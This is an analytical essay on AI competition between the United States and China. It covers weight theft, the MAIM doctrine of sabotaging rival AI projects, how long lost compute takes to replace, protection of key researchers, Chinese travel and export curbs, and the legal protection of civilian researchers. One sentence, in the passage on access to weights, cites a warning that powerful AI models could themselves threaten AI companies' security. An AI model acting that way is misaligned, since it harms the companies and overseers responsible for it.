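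Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could probably steal a leading American model if it wanted to. They estimated that China was then about six months behind the United States, and thought theft could keep it competitive even if its own companies couldn't keep up. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report by Gladstone AI, a firm that consults for the US government. Gladstone judged that neither AI companies nor their data centers could keep weights safe from a determined state. OpenAI replied that the claims about its security appeared outdated. Researchers told Gladstone that security had improved somewhat in the previous year, but not nearly enough.

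### Deterrence by threatening AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* is best known for arguing that states will sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that states have little reason to attempt a bid for dominance if they expect rivals to disable it. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and want them to preserve it by agreeing on what counts as a threat and letting each other inspect projects.

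Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions, from espionage through covert and open sabotage to physical attacks on data centers and wider conflict. Stealing weights is on one of the lower rungs. The ladder has no rung for depriving a program of its researchers, which suggests that they see machines and models as the assets that matter most.

They give two reasons for concentrating on chips. Leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers, and training compute has a correlation of over 95% with performance on standard benchmarks. Neither shows that researchers are easy to replace. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, so they benefit from methods that people discovered in the meantime. And researchers, though a small part of the budget, can still determine how well a company spends the rest.

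Elsewhere, Hendrycks and colleagues do treat people as important. They want the United States to make immigration easier for AI scientists, and they point out that many of the top researchers in any American government project to build superintelligence would have to be Chinese nationals. Such a project would depend on people its main rival might also want.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would work in practice. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable and can be traced to the attacker, AI progress is gradual, may be hard to observe, and gives a rival no obvious point at which to act. A threat to sabotage a project also may not be believable, because the country making it would risk a much larger war. They cite a 2018 US policy document under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They also argue that sabotage might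 not achieve much, because a country can rebuild data centers and move training elsewhere. This objection is the most relevant to a program's dependence on computing power.

A reader who defended MAIM in reply agreed that nuclear deterrence is much more stable, but thought the objections went too far. The reader argued that rivals could act once thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated AI research, because this stage would probably last months and other states could detect it. If so, automation that makes a program less dependent on its staff could also make a rival more willing to attack its data centers. The reader also counted stealing weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between two countries even though it doesn't damage the owner's model.

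### How long computing power takes to replace

Amazon lost computing power to drone strikes during the Iran war. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported in early March that the strikes had damaged three Amazon sites. Almost two months later, Amazon still expected repairs in the United Arab Emirates to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

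Some of Amazon's customers recovered much sooner. EnterpriseAM, a business news site, came back online after moving to Amazon data centers elsewhere and restoring some of its data from its own systems. But a website needs little computing power, and Amazon had plenty to spare in other regions. An AI program that already uses nearly all its chips couldn't move a large training run as easily.

The Gladstone report that Perrigo describes estimates that some kinds of sabotage could put a $2 billion data center out of service for six months to a year. Many of the parts needed for repairs have waiting lists of several years. China makes most of the world's supply of some of these parts, so recovery could depend on a rival's willingness to sell them.

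Nobody has experience of a whole country losing much of its computing power. A quantitative model of the United States and China estimates how long such a loss would delay two milestones: AI systems better than the best human researchers, and superintelligence. It assumes that each milestone requires a certain amount of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Its forecasts of software progress come from the group behind the AI Futures Model. In the model, China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute, but tighter chip controls reduce its share to 9% by the time of the loss.

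In the model, losing between 50% and 90% of a country's existing chips at once causes little delay, because computing power is growing so fast that most of what the country will have in a few years doesn't exist yet. Suppose a country's stock of chips normally triples in a year, so that it adds two chips for every one it has. If it loses 90% of its chips but keeps adding new ones on schedule, after a year it will have 2.1 times its original stock instead of 3 times, which puts it about four months behind.

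Losing the factories that make the chips causes a much longer delay, up to nearly ten times as long, because it prevents growth in computing power. The delay shrinks as the country approaches superintelligence, because it has already installed most of the chips it needs. The delay is longer if the country also keeps losing its new data centers, but even then a loss in the last year before superintelligence never causes a delay of more than three years. The model's author suggests assuming that large attacks cause a delay of roughly one to five years.

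A government can also reduce the delay by giving the leading company most of the remaining chips. Under the model's assumptions, the government could hand over 90% of them and 90% of all new ones, and the company would use them only for AI research. This would nearly cancel out the combined loss of data centers and chip factories.

For example, suppose the leading company has 25% of the country's compute and spends 37% of that on serving customers, the share in the model's starting assumptions. That leaves about 16% of the country's compute for its research. If the country then loses 80% of its chips, and the company gets 90% of the rest and uses it all for research, it has 18% of the original total, slightly more than before. Its research wouldn't slow down, though its customers and every other company in the country would be badly hurt.

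These results depend on the country still spending as much as it had planned. The author expects that private investors would be reluctant to build new data centers after an attack, so the government would have to pay for them. If it didn't, the delay could be much longer. The model also covers only the loss of computing power. The country keeps its algorithms, its weights and the people who know how to use them, which are a large part of why it recovers. A country that also lost its leading research staff might choose much worse experiments for its remaining chips.

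### Whether leading experts need protection

Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on chips and weights, but Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, considers people the most exposed part of America's AI effort. Frazier lists five inputs to AI progress: compute, data, algorithms, energy and talent. Laws or physical security protect the first four, but the United States has no clear strategy for protecting its AI experts from foreign threats. Frazier argues that these experts are few and militarily valuable, like the nuclear scientists whom other states have targeted.

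Frazier acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because nuclear scientists usually work for a government on weapons while AI experts mostly work for companies on products with many uses. The essay's evidence for the value of AI experts is their pay, investment in startups with famous founders, and the staff revolt at OpenAI when the board dismissed Sam Altman. None of this measures how much AI progress would slow without these experts.

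The most specific example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Frazier credits its progress to about 200 researchers, and Hoover Institution research found that roughly a quarter of the company's researchers had spent time at American institutions. Frazier reasons that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by keeping those 50 or so people from returning to China, though he doesn't recommend it. But time at an American institution doesn't make someone a key researcher, and DeepSeek might have found other people.

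If all 200 were equally productive and nobody replaced the 50, the square-root formula implies that DeepSeek would have lost about 13% of its output. If it had also had agents doing nine times as much work as its staff, and those agents needed no direction, it would have lost only 1.3%. Automation would then greatly weaken the argument that a small number of experts deserve special protection. But if the 50 included most of the people who could direct the agents, automation would strengthen that argument, as in the earlier example where a program lost 69% of its output by losing five people.

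Frazier thinks that harm to a few experts might lead some of their colleagues to leave the field or move to a country that protected them better. Another country could then gain researchers from a program that had lost only a few to violence. Agents would make up for the departures only if they could do the work of everyone who left.

Some people also matter to a rival because they have access to the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues count insiders among the main risks to an AI project, since a rival could recruit or coerce them. Even a systems administrator whose absence would hardly slow the program might be able to expose a model worth more than any one person's research. Automation makes a stolen model more valuable, because it could do the work of many researchers.

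Giving fewer people access to the weights would reduce the risk of a leak. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of exposing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 10% with 100 people and about 1% with ten. A program that needs fewer staff could restrict access in this way, so automation might make a leak less likely as well as more damaging. The program would have to be careful about its agents, though, because powerful AI models could themselves threaten the security of AI companies, as the Gladstone report warns.

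Frazier proposes three ways to protect experts. The most ambitious is a voluntary program resembling US witness protection, with guards and perhaps relocation. The government could instead subsidize companies' own security, or set up channels for companies and security agencies to share warnings about travel and threats. Witness protection costs a little over $80,000 per person a year, so protecting 100 experts would cost about $8 million a year, much less than Meta reportedly offered one researcher. The real cost would be higher because well-known experts wouldn't agree to live anonymously.

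Protection can also give a government power over the people it protects. Frazier describes the Soviet geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, whose government began keeping a record of his activities in 1929 and seized him in 1940. To prevent such abuses, Frazier wants any program for AI experts to be transparent and clearly accountable.

### China's limits on researchers' travel

China has put more effort into keeping its researchers than into protecting them from attack. In March 2025 it advised leading AI executives not to visit the United States, partly because it feared that companies there would recruit them, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 it required certain founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China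 expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The government had long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, but extending them to private firms was unusual.

Officials reportedly add people to the list because of their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. This suggests that Beijing believes key researchers exist and that a rival could benefit from hiring them, though Beijing could be wrong. The reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list.

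In September the Chinese government extended its travel approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). A researcher whose family has to stay in China has less reason to accept a job overseas.

A separate regulation took effect on September 15. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) explains that China can stop people from leaving if they have broken rules on exports or technology trade in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, two lawyers who analyzed the regulation, say it applies only to people who have committed a violation, and that the authorities can't stop someone from leaving solely because of their job or employer. The approval requirement in the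 earlier reports appears to go further, since it covers people who haven't been accused of breaking a rule. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says outsiders won't know how broadly China applies the regulation until there are cases.

Travel limits can prevent a rival from hiring a researcher, but they don't replace one who retires or dies, and in the long run they may make replacements harder to find. The Straits Times points out that the limits could make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit, and that ambitious engineers may move abroad early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. China would then keep more of its present research leaders but have fewer people to succeed them. That might benefit China if AI systems learn to direct research within a few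 years, but it could hurt the country if they don't.

In October 2026, China also proposed restricting exports of the weights and source code of its most advanced AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft would apply to some models with at least 2 trillion parameters and to those that rank among the world's top ten on certain measures. It exempts technology that is already open source, which is a large exception because many leading Chinese companies publish their weights. Once a company has published a model's weights, a rival with enough chips can run the model without hiring anyone or stealing anything.

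### The legal status of civilian researchers

International law prohibits attacks on civilians in wartime. Frazier traces this prohibition to the principle of distinction, which requires armies to distinguish between civilians and combatants. The principle is part of customary international law, which binds all states, and of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which binds the countries that have joined it.

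The dispute is over which researchers count as civilians and when they might lose their protection. Civilians can lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities, but Frazier calls this an elusive standard. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt, whom the essay quotes, thinks it typically has to be applied case by case. Frazier says the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual treats scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants. An AI researcher at a private company may do neither, even if her employer sells the model she works on to an army. Frazier wants the law to be clearer about such cases, so that a government can't use a loose standard to justify an attack.

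In peacetime there are no hostilities for a researcher to take part in, and killing her would be murder under ordinary criminal law. A government couldn't easily claim self-defense either. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, concludes that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an actual or imminent armed attack on the United States. Corn and Jensen think some cyber operations against China's AI data could be lawful because those operations would fall short of a use of force, though others might be illegal interference in China's affairs. Their argument concerns data and computer systems and offers no basis for harming the people who work on them.
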